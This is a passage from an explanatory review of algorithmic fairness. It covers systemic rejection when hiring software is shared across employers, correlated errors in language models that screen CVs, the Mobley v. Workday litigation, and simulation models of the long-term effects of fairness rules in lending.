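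pymetrics stores the game results and uses them again if the person applies to another client within 330 days. Someone who plays badly one afternoon because of a headache therefore carries that record from employer to employer for eleven months. Some employers even share a model. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two such positions would get the same score twice. Few people did, so most of the repetition must have come from different models that used the same stored record.

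To calculate systemic rejection, take the N people who applied to exactly k positions. The observed rate is

observed rate = (people with no recommendation) / N

For the baseline, let s₁ be the share of applicants whom the model for the first position recommends, s₂ the share for the second, and so on. If the decisions were independent, a person would get no recommendation with probability

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

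The baseline is the average of this product over all N people, each with the positions they actually applied to.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same four positions, whose models recommend 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% of applicants. If the decisions were independent, the chance of being rejected for all four would be 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.027, so about 27 people should get no recommendation. If 100 get none, the decisions are correlated.

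In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions were independent and each position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the baseline would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten. Independent decisions would produce that figure only if each position rejected about 72% of its applicants. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

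These percentages describe a small part of the data, since about 84% of the applicants applied only once. About 35,700 people applied to four positions, so the 10% is roughly 3,600 people. Only 522 applied to ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.

Part of the excess may also reflect who keeps applying. People who find a job usually stop, while people rejected by every model have a reason to try again. People with long application histories will therefore tend to be those who were rejected early, even if the models have nothing in common.

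A simulation in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Nobody failed every model, and even the least successful person passed 52, though passing only gets an application in front of a recruiter. Because no one applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to the models that had already scored them and any others that shared applicants with those, about 145 models on average. When they drew positions at random from these sets, systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

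### What the excess can be blamed on

Rejections can also cluster, whatever method each employer uses, because some people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the systemic rejections were mistakes.

They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but not all from the same vendor.

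| Number of applications | pymetrics applicants, observed rate | Fictitious applicants, observed rate | Fictitious applicants, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Systemic rejection starts higher in the experiment because only about a quarter of the applications led to a callback, but it falls much faster as applications increase. A statistical test found no significant difference between the observed rates and the baseline across all numbers of applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single provider.

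This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Kline's team designed the fictitious applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that would make rejections cluster among real people. The repeat applicants were also partly constructed, because Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as one person's if they matched on name, race, gender and several other traits, though other details such as the address differed. A better test would follow the same real people as they apply to employers that use unrelated vendors.

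The pymetrics data also contain a group disparity that pooled figures hide. Over all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is about 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reported similar pooled results. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its pooled rates for men and women could be equal.

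When analyzed separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Nearly 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact against their group. If every racial group applying to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful one, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more. These counts are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. They also do not show whether the same Black applicants were disadvantaged repeatedly.

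The study has other limits. Its data end in 2022, and game-based tests may behave differently from software that reads CVs. The data also don't include employers' final decisions. The study treats "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position received 2,404 applications, too many for people to review them all. That is reasonable for high-volume hiring, but a recruiter who looked at some low scorers could have advanced a few of the people the study counts as systemically rejected.

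### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers can now choose among many language models to read CVs, and this variety would protect applicants if the models made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, first with multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models from one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins.

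They then had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate employers that each interview their top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. If all 20 employers used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. Slightly more applicants got no interview than in the random mix when employers used models from one company, or the latest model from each company.

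Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left about 60 times as much as there would be if the models had made independent decisions. Some of the remaining exclusion may be justified, since the simulated employers all advertised the same job and some of the CVs may have been a poor fit. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could make less similar mistakes, but the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes suggests otherwise.

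Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 30 employers each had to fill one job from a pool of 60 applicants, so half of the applicants went without a job whatever software the employers used. Successful applicants got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who can send many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job if all employers used the same model, and about seven times as likely if employers ranked applicants at random.

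### The argument from a fixed number of jobs

This result is central to Hedden and Raghavan's (2026) defence of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan also co-developed the 2021 model of competing firms. The 2026 paper focuses on fully automated hiring, in which every firm uses an algorithm to rank all the candidates.

The argument they criticise is that firms with a shared algorithm rank everyone in the same order, so a person whom one firm rejects will fail at all the others. On this argument, monoculture therefore shuts out more people than *polyculture*, in which firms use different algorithms.

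Hedden and Raghavan accept the premise but deny the inference, because once the first firm hires its favourite, that person leaves the pool and the runner-up becomes the second firm's first choice. They also deny the conclusion, because with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them, a point they credit to Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg. Polyculture seems to exclude fewer people only if we assume that firms hire everyone above a fixed score, which would require more jobs under polyculture.

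This reply holds only if the number of jobs does not depend on the software, firms fill all their vacancies, and each person takes only one job. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some searches may fail if firms pursue the same candidates, but they treat this as a small caveat. They think lending and college admissions are roughly similar to hiring, because lenders have limited money and colleges have limited places. Fraud checks on benefit claims are different because agencies can stop payments to any number of people. A flaw in software that several agencies share could therefore increase the number of claimants whom all of them refuse.

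The reply also concerns who ends up with a job, whereas the pymetrics study measured who got past screening. Creel argues in later work that applicants have had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. In their view, getting past the screen usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job. On that view, the rates of 10% and 4% do not estimate how many people monoculture leaves unemployed. Still, someone who has to send 25 applications instead of 10 loses time and income, even if they eventually find work.

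Critics can restate the objection in terms of groups. One algorithm might rank a whole racial group last, but 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a person can miss out under polyculture without being last on any list. If each firm has a different favourite, someone every firm ranks second gets nothing. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out under either system. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and safer if none is. The pymetrics results suggest that real cases fall between these extremes, since models from a single vendor varied in whether they showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

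One can also object that a fixed shared ranking gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while polyculture may give most people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm can include some randomness. They also doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance at all. Even if it does, and the fair chances for two candidates are 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

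### When the same people come last every year

A fixed number of jobs determines how many people miss out each year, but not whether they are the same people. Suppose the 100 candidates compete for the 90 jobs every year for ten years, which leads to 100 person-years of unemployment in total. If the ranking never changes, the same ten people are out of work for the whole decade. If ten people are picked at random each year, about 65 people are out of work at least once, and almost nobody for more than a few years. In the grid from the thousand-person example, the number of jobs fixes the column totals but not the row totals. Pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed therefore does not answer an objection about cumulative harm.

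Hedden and Raghavan respond to this separately. They argue that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. They add that polyculture, too, can leave the same person out repeatedly. In one of their examples, Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B misses out again. Finally, they argue that polyculture may be more accurate because it combines more information, and accurate systems should not change their decisions much from year to year.

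In the three-candidate case, suppose two firms use random rankings of the candidates that never change, and chance decides which firm hires first each year. If the firms share one ranking, the same person misses out every year. If they have separate rankings, the same person misses out in two successive years with probability 11/12. A different person misses out in the second year only if the firms have the same favourite (a probability of 1/3), disagree about the other two candidates (1/2), and hire in a different order from the year before (1/2). Hedden and Raghavan are therefore right that separate algorithms make little difference when the same firms keep applying the same rankings.

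But suppose the candidates face two new firms each year. If the new firms also use the shared ranking, the person who came last before comes last again. If they make their own independent rankings, the chance that the same person misses out falls to one in three. Polyculture mainly helps people who can move on to an employer that has not yet judged them, which is what most job seekers try to do. Monoculture removes much of that opportunity. The benefit of polyculture will be smaller in practice because separate models make correlated errors.

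Changing the rankings over time may not help the people at the bottom either. An algorithm that rewards recent experience will favour those who had a job last year, so anyone who wasn't hired enters the next round with a weaker record. Bommasani and colleagues warn that long unemployment can reduce a person's chance of future interviews. The disadvantage then compounds over repeated rounds, whether employers use one algorithm or many.

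It matters whether the algorithm is right to keep ranking the same people last. If other candidates would do the jobs better, more varied software would mostly shift unemployment to those stronger candidates. If a shared algorithm has made a mistake about someone, the mistake keeps counting against them until the algorithm or their record changes.

Hedden and Raghavan find other objections to monoculture more persuasive. Firms with different algorithms collectively have more information, and they are more likely to discover good candidates whom one algorithm would overlook. In their simulations, polyculture outperformed a single algorithm of similar quality on both counts. A shared algorithm that pooled all the firms' information did as well as polyculture or better, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

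### Mobley v. Workday

A US federal court is now considering whether a software vendor can be liable for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening tools from the vendor, Workday, and was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes two of the applications. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The other was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there.

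Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, ruling that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it without telling employers. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it appeared that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

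In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim against Workday as a group. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) identifies the central issue as whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, whatever weight each employer gives to its output. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics assessments. Workday told the court that the connector in question only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

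In March 2026, the judge held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page lists a June ruling that allowed claims under California law to proceed and a July ruling that denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.

On 10 November, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the two filings, the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported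 the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

If that last claim is correct, a long run of rejections is weaker evidence that Workday's software was responsible. But people probably joined the case because almost every employer they applied to had rejected them, so similar results at both kinds of employer would not be surprising even if the software did some harm. A more informative comparison would include applicants who succeeded.

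Mobley's 100 rejections are also hard to interpret without knowing how often similar applicants are rejected. If each employer independently rejected 90% of them, about one in 38,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If each employer rejected 97%, it would be about one in 20. Workday claims that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants, so some very long runs of rejections would occur by chance. Showing that the software caused such runs would require records of which applications it scored, what results employers received and what happened to comparable people.

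As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin is due to hear both of the company's November requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members will have to pursue their claims individually.

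## Models in which a decision changes a person's next score

A loan changes the borrower's record, because repaying it makes the next loan easier to get and defaulting makes it harder. But the same hiring software can reject an applicant at fifty employers without changing the applicant's record. Researchers have used mathematical models of lending to study *long-term fairness*, meaning fairness judged over a period in which decisions change the people being judged.

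### A single loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model that much later work extends. A bank sees each applicant's credit score, which determines p, the probability that the applicant would repay a loan. Borrowers gain c₊ points if they repay and lose c₋ points if they default, so the expected change in a borrower's score is

expected change = p × c₊ − (1 − p) × c₋

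In the paper's simulations, scores range from 300 to 850, repaying adds 75 points, and defaulting subtracts 150. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. For a borrower with a 2/3 chance of repaying, the average change is zero because the expected gain and expected loss are both 50 points.

The bank has its own break-even point. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit from a borrower who repays with probability p is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because a bank can lose the whole sum it lends but earns only the interest. A bank that only maximises profit then never lowers a group's average score, since it lends only to people whose scores would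 rise on average. But it also refuses everyone with p between the borrower's break-even point of 2/3 and 0.8, whose scores would rise on average too.

Suppose a disadvantaged group, A, has 100 members. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The table shows how the group's average score changes as the bank lowers its threshold, if people without loans keep their current scores.

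| Whom the bank lends to | Loans | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 90% band | 10 | +5.25 points |
| The 75% band as well | 30 | +9 points |
| The 60% band as well | 60 | +4.5 points |
| Half of the 40% band as well | 80 | −7.5 points |
| Everyone | 100 | −19.5 points |

A profit-maximising bank would stop at the 90% band. Including the 75% band helps the group, because those borrowers gain 18.75 points each on average. Borrowers in the 60% band lose 15 points each on average, so lending to them reduces the group's gains. After 67 or 68 loans, the group is no better off than if the bank had made none. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's average score *active harm*. They use *relative harm* for a result worse than the profit-maximising bank's, such as the 4.5-point gain in the table.

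### Why a fairness rule can lead to too many loans

Suppose the bank also serves a more advantaged group, B, with 900 members, of whom 720 have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 60% chance. Without a fairness rule, it lends to 80% of B and 10% of A. Demographic parity requires it to lend to both groups at the same rate. Its expected profit is 50 if it cuts B's rate to 10% and 290 if it raises A's rate to 80%, so it raises A's rate. The extra loans to A lose money, but they are few compared with the profitable loans to B that the bank would otherwise give up. Under this policy, group A's average score falls by 7.5 points.

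Equal opportunity has almost the same effect here. The bank lends to 86% of the people in B who would repay. Many of the people in A who would repay are in the lower bands, so the bank has to make about 79 loans to reach the same share of them, and A's average score falls by about 7 points.

The result depends heavily on the size of the groups. If A made up a quarter of all applicants, the most profitable way to satisfy demographic parity would be to lend to 60% of each group, and A would gain 4.5 points, slightly less than with no rule. If the groups were equal in size, the bank would lend to 30% of each. Group A would then gain 9 points, the best result in the table, though B would get far fewer loans than before. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough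 share of the population. A similar result holds for equal opportunity.

Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend too little to a disadvantaged group. This can happen when nearly all the creditworthy members of the group have very high scores and the rest have very low ones. A profit-maximising bank may then already lend to a larger share of the creditworthy people in this group than in the other, and it may cut its lending to the disadvantaged group to equalise the two shares.

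Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which came with repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity caused active harm by lowering the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed their average by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither caused active harm. When the bank lost ten times as much, the repayment probability at which it broke even rose to about 0.91, and none of the policies caused active harm. A very cautious bank refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness rule can help more people.

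If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, and a rule that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help the group. Liu and colleagues also suggest an alternative to fairness rules, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would make 30 loans to A. To do this, the bank would need to know how loans change scores.

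The main version of the model assumes that refusal does not change a person's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a real score slightly, and show how to include this effect. The assumption matters for cumulative harm because refusal may push someone towards a more expensive lender, as in the earlier example of compounding. If refusal lowered the score by 50 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with a repayment chance above (150 − 50) / 225, or about 0.44. Many of the loans that look harmful when compared with no change would then do less harm than refusal.

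The model also tracks group averages, which don't show what happens to individuals. Borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying gain 18.75 points on average, but three in four gain 75 points and the fourth loses 150.

### From one round to many

These individual differences matter more when people apply again. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have an 85% chance of repaying, and the bank's threshold is 80%. About 150 of them default on the first loan and each lose 150 points. If that takes them below the threshold, the bank refuses their next application. Refusal leaves their scores unchanged in this model, so they never qualify again, even though they started out as creditworthy as the borrowers who repaid.

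Researchers usually describe repeated decisions with a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the *state* describes the current situation, such as loan applicants' credit scores, and the decision-maker chooses an *action*, such as lending or refusing. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a *reward*, such as the bank's profit, measures how well the decision-maker did. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier decisions matter only through their effect on the state. If the state contains only a credit score, the model treats someone who has used up their savings after three refusals the same as someone with the same score who has never applied.

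A Google team that included Alexander D'Amour used simulation to extend the lending model to many rounds (Srinivasan, *ML-fairness-gym*, 2020). Their software lets a decision-making program act repeatedly on a simulated population. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), its first four environments covered lending, college admissions, monitoring sites for incidents and allocating vaccines.

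In the lending simulation, the bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did. The group received considerably more loans, but the gap in credit scores widened. Whether the group was better off therefore depends on whether one counts loans or scores. Srinivasan leaves this question open. More loans clearly help if people needed the money for an emergency, but the benefit is less clear if defaults cut borrowers off from later credit.

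The team also found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step but violate it overall. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups in a good year and 40% in a bad year. Group 1 has 100 creditworthy applicants in the good year and 50 in the bad year, and group 2 has 50 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank accepts 100 of 150 creditworthy people in group 1 (67%) and 80 of 150 in group 2 (53%). This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears in the total.

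### The same rule with opposite effects

A bank's decision may also change how people behave. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied a population in which each person is either qualified or unqualified at any time. The decision-maker sees only a score, so the model is a partially observed Markov decision process. After each decision, a person may become qualified or stop being qualified.

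Acceptance could raise or lower these chances. Accepted people may gain resources or encouragement that help them qualify next time, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. They may also have less reason to make an effort, the "lack of motivation" effect. Zhang and colleagues compared the long-run gap between two groups with and without a fairness rule. They assumed that scores are equally informative for both groups, but that people in one group find it harder to become or stay qualified. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the gap or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates.

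A simplified calculation shows why. Let g₁ be the probability that a qualified person stays qualified and g₀ the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified. In the long run, the share of a group that is qualified settles at

g₀ / (g₀ + 1 − g₁)

Suppose that in group 1, acceptance raises g₁ from 70% to 90% and g₀ from 20% to 40%. In group 2, it raises g₁ from 50% to 70% and g₀ from 10% to 30%. The bank accepts 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 without a fairness rule, and 45% of each group with one. To keep the calculation short, suppose these acceptance rates stay fixed and do not depend on who is qualified. The lack-of-motivation case swaps the probabilities for accepted and refused people.

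| | Group 1 qualified | Group 2 qualified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up, no rule | 64% | 27% | 37 points |
| Leg-up, equal rates | 58% | 32% | 26 points |
| Lack of motivation, no rule | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| Lack of motivation, equal rates | 62% | 35% | 27 points |

The rule increases acceptance in group 2 in both cases. That helps the group if acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, and hurts it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also show that a fairness rule can create a gap between groups that would otherwise have reached the same qualification rate, when equally qualified people in the two groups tend to have different scores. If people's chances of becoming or staying qualified differ too much between the groups, no choice of thresholds can equalise qualification rates in the long run. Direct support, such as training for people who have just received or been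 refused a loan, can raise qualification rates in every case.

It is unclear which case describes lending. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default, which falls between the two cases. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result for such combinations. Their simulations with the American credit scores assumed the leg-up effect, and demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of data and found that equal opportunity did better than demographic parity for Black borrowers' average scores. They measured a different outcome over a single round, but they also made a different assumption about what happens to people who receive a loan they cannot repay.

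These models do not always reach a stable long-run state. In simulations that started from criminal records, Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of transition probabilities for each type of effect. When lack of motivation dominated, reoffending rates kept oscillating under 29% of the sets. The results of an audit of such a system could depend on the year it took place.

All of these models take the decision-maker's point of view and summarise the population by group. *Precarity* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and co-authors, 2021) instead simulates what a series of decisions does to the people who receive them. Precarity is instability in a person's life, in which one bad outcome spreads to other decisions and other aspects of well-being. In the simulations, the ruinous after-effects of a negative decision differed between income classes, and policy interventions could reduce them. Nokhiz and co-authors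 argue that studying such effects requires moving away from aggregate measures. Their approach is close to the person-level measures described earlier.

### When a fairer policy helps the lender too

A bank's predictions of repayment can change repayment, because the bank uses them to decide who gets a loan. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that affect what they predict. The policy that works best on past data may not be the best one after its decisions change the population.

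Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, applied this idea to the trade-off between profit and fairness. On past data, a lender usually has to give up some profit to become fairer. They asked whether a fairer policy could be at least as good for both sides, and better for one, after each policy had changed the population it was applied to.

If a borrower's chance of repaying is 0.8, the lender's break-even point, the lender expects no profit or loss on a first loan. If repaying that loan raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next one to 0.88, the lender expects to earn 0.88 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.4 on the second loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the second application and loses nothing more. Lending the first time therefore gives an expected second-round profit of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, whereas a borrower refused at the start would still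 be at or below break-even. Because the expected loss on a first loan just below break-even is close to zero, lowering the threshold slightly can increase later profit.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this gain is enough when fairness means reducing the refusal rate of the worst-off group, a standard they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. Under that standard, giving more weight to fairness never makes the lender stricter with anyone. If people at the margin cost the lender less after acceptance than after refusal, a lender that ignores fairness, or gives it very little weight, could choose a fairer policy that does at least as well in the second round for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them.

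The result is weaker if fairness means equal refusal rates, because a lender can then equalise the rates partly by refusing more people in the advantaged group. Fairness then benefits the lender only if the later profit it gains from the disadvantaged group outweighs what it loses on the advantaged group. In a simulation with the 2003 American credit scores, where white applicants made up 88% of the population, the gain did not outweigh the loss, and the lender did best in the second round with no weight on fairness.

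Under the Rawlsian standard, the benefit depended on how much a repaid loan raised a person's score. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a default lowered the score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. They measured the weight on fairness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 represents a lender that considers only its own losses.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this are worse than some higher weight | Score threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
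|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change.

The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out what the lender lost on the additional first-round loans. Those losses are small just below the break-even point but could be considerable at a threshold of 580. The fairness measure also counts only refusals, so it leaves out changes in scores. If repaying adds 75 points, borrowers with less than a 2/3 chance of repaying still lose points on average, as in the original model.

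### When a lender gains because borrowers decline

A lender's results can also improve because the people it lends to have become worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for lenders who judge their decisions by accuracy, counting it as an error to lend to someone who defaults or to refuse someone who would have repaid.

Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying a loan. A default would cut this chance to 15%, and repaying would leave it unchanged. If the lender refuses the applicant in both rounds, the second refusal has a 45% chance of being a mistake. Now suppose a fairness rule leads the lender to accept the applicant in the first round. The applicant has a 55% chance of defaulting, in which case the lender refuses the next application with a 15% chance of being wrong. If the applicant repays, the lender makes a second loan, which has a 55% chance of being a mistake. The expected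 number of errors in the second round is 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.33, compared with 0.45 when the lender refuses both times. The lender appears more accurate, although accepting the applicant could only leave their chance of repaying unchanged or lower it.

Valdrighi and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation where default lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants became less likely to repay, yet the accuracy-based measure improved. A measure based on profit from the loans made did not improve. The simulation was deliberately extreme, but it shows that an error rate can improve because earlier decisions damaged people's records.

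### A simulated economy of borrowers

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger lending simulation, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The starting population comes from a public dataset of income records, in which men are wealthier on average. People become richer when they repay a loan. Wealthier groups apply more often, and approvals encourage more applications from the same group.

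The lender in the simulation is a program that learns from experience. Palit and colleagues compared programs trained only for profit with others trained for both profit and a fairness goal. The results below are averages over ten runs for programs that accounted for how applicants would respond to their decisions.

| What the program tried to achieve | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
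|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The penalty for unequal approval had little lasting effect because the program soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, after which the penalty no longer influenced it. But men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person, so the wealth gap continued to widen. The penalty for unequal wealth almost eliminated the gap but reduced profit by about a third. It kept influencing the program because the gap was always liable to reopen.

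Palit and colleagues also counted the individuals who never received a loan. When the programs pursued equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never got one, depending on the exact goal. With the penalty for unequal wealth, almost everyone got at least one. The group figures alone would not have shown how many people never got a loan. A program that tried to raise the lower of the two approval rates finished with an average wealth gap of only 208, but it never lent to about a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women.

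The success of the wealth penalty depended on the learning method. A program that used the same penalty but did not account for how applicants would respond earned only 0.37 million. Women's wealth also grew about five times as fast as men's under this program, so a lender that used such a method could replace one gap with another.

Palit and colleagues describe their equal-opportunity result as an example of delayed impact, but the mechanism differs from the one in Liu and colleagues' model. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so excessive lending cannot make anyone poorer. The disadvantaged group falls behind because it applies for and receives fewer loans. The simulation therefore cannot test whether a lender that closes the wealth gap also leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot repay. Each person's risk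 of default is also fixed, so becoming wealthier does not make anyone less likely to default.

### How much the models depend on their assumptions

All four lending models below start from real data, but none uses follow-up data on real applicants to estimate how a loan or a refusal affects a person.

| Model | Taken from real data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates by race | Points gained and lost on a loan; no effect of refusal |
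| Zhang and colleagues | Credit scores; criminal records | Chances of becoming or staying qualified after each decision |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates by race | Points gained and lost after repayment, default or refusal |
| Palit and colleagues | Starting population, from income records | Gains in wealth; no loss from default; who applies again |

The models take people's starting scores from data, but they rely on assumptions about how each decision changes those scores. Three of them use the same kind of credit data but produce different results for demographic parity, so it is hard to use any one of them to predict what a fairness rule would do at a particular bank. Simulating more rounds of decisions does not solve the problem, because an error in the assumed rule for score changes can grow with each round. Liu and colleagues analyzed only one round,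 partly because economic conditions may matter more than the bank's decisions do over longer periods.

Agreement between simulations is weak evidence that they are accurate, because two models with the same mistaken assumption about refusal can produce similar wrong results. The results of *FairSense* (2025), a tool for analysing long-term fairness, depend on how faithfully the simulated environment represents the real one. Its developers compared the results with earlier analyses, not with real outcomes.

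Many models, including the one by Liu and colleagues, also assume that the bank knows every applicant's chance of repaying. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulated lending in which the bank learned whether applicants repaid only if it had accepted them. In that simulation, existing fairness-aware algorithms behaved much like one that ignored fairness, and could not correct unfairness in the whole population. A new method designed for this restriction did as well on fairness as one with access to every outcome.

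The models are more useful for testing general claims. A claim that demographic parity or equal opportunity always benefits a disadvantaged group over time is false if one plausible set of assumptions contradicts it, and Liu and colleagues provided such a set. The models also show what researchers would need to measure. A bank considering a lower threshold needs to know what happens to people just below the current threshold if they receive a loan, compared with what happens if they do not. An average over all borrowers would not show this, because most are well above the threshold.

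Some methods replace part of the guesswork with records. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to show which decisions affect which later outcomes. A researcher who knows the transition rule can simulate a new policy. Otherwise, the researcher may be able to estimate the new policy's effects from decisions made under an old one, provided the causal assumptions hold. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains a new model to satisfy limits on delayed effects, using a measure of how each person fared after an existing system's prediction. A bank could use either approach only if it had tracked people after its decisions, including those it refused.

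## Feedback through the records a system learns from and the people who leave

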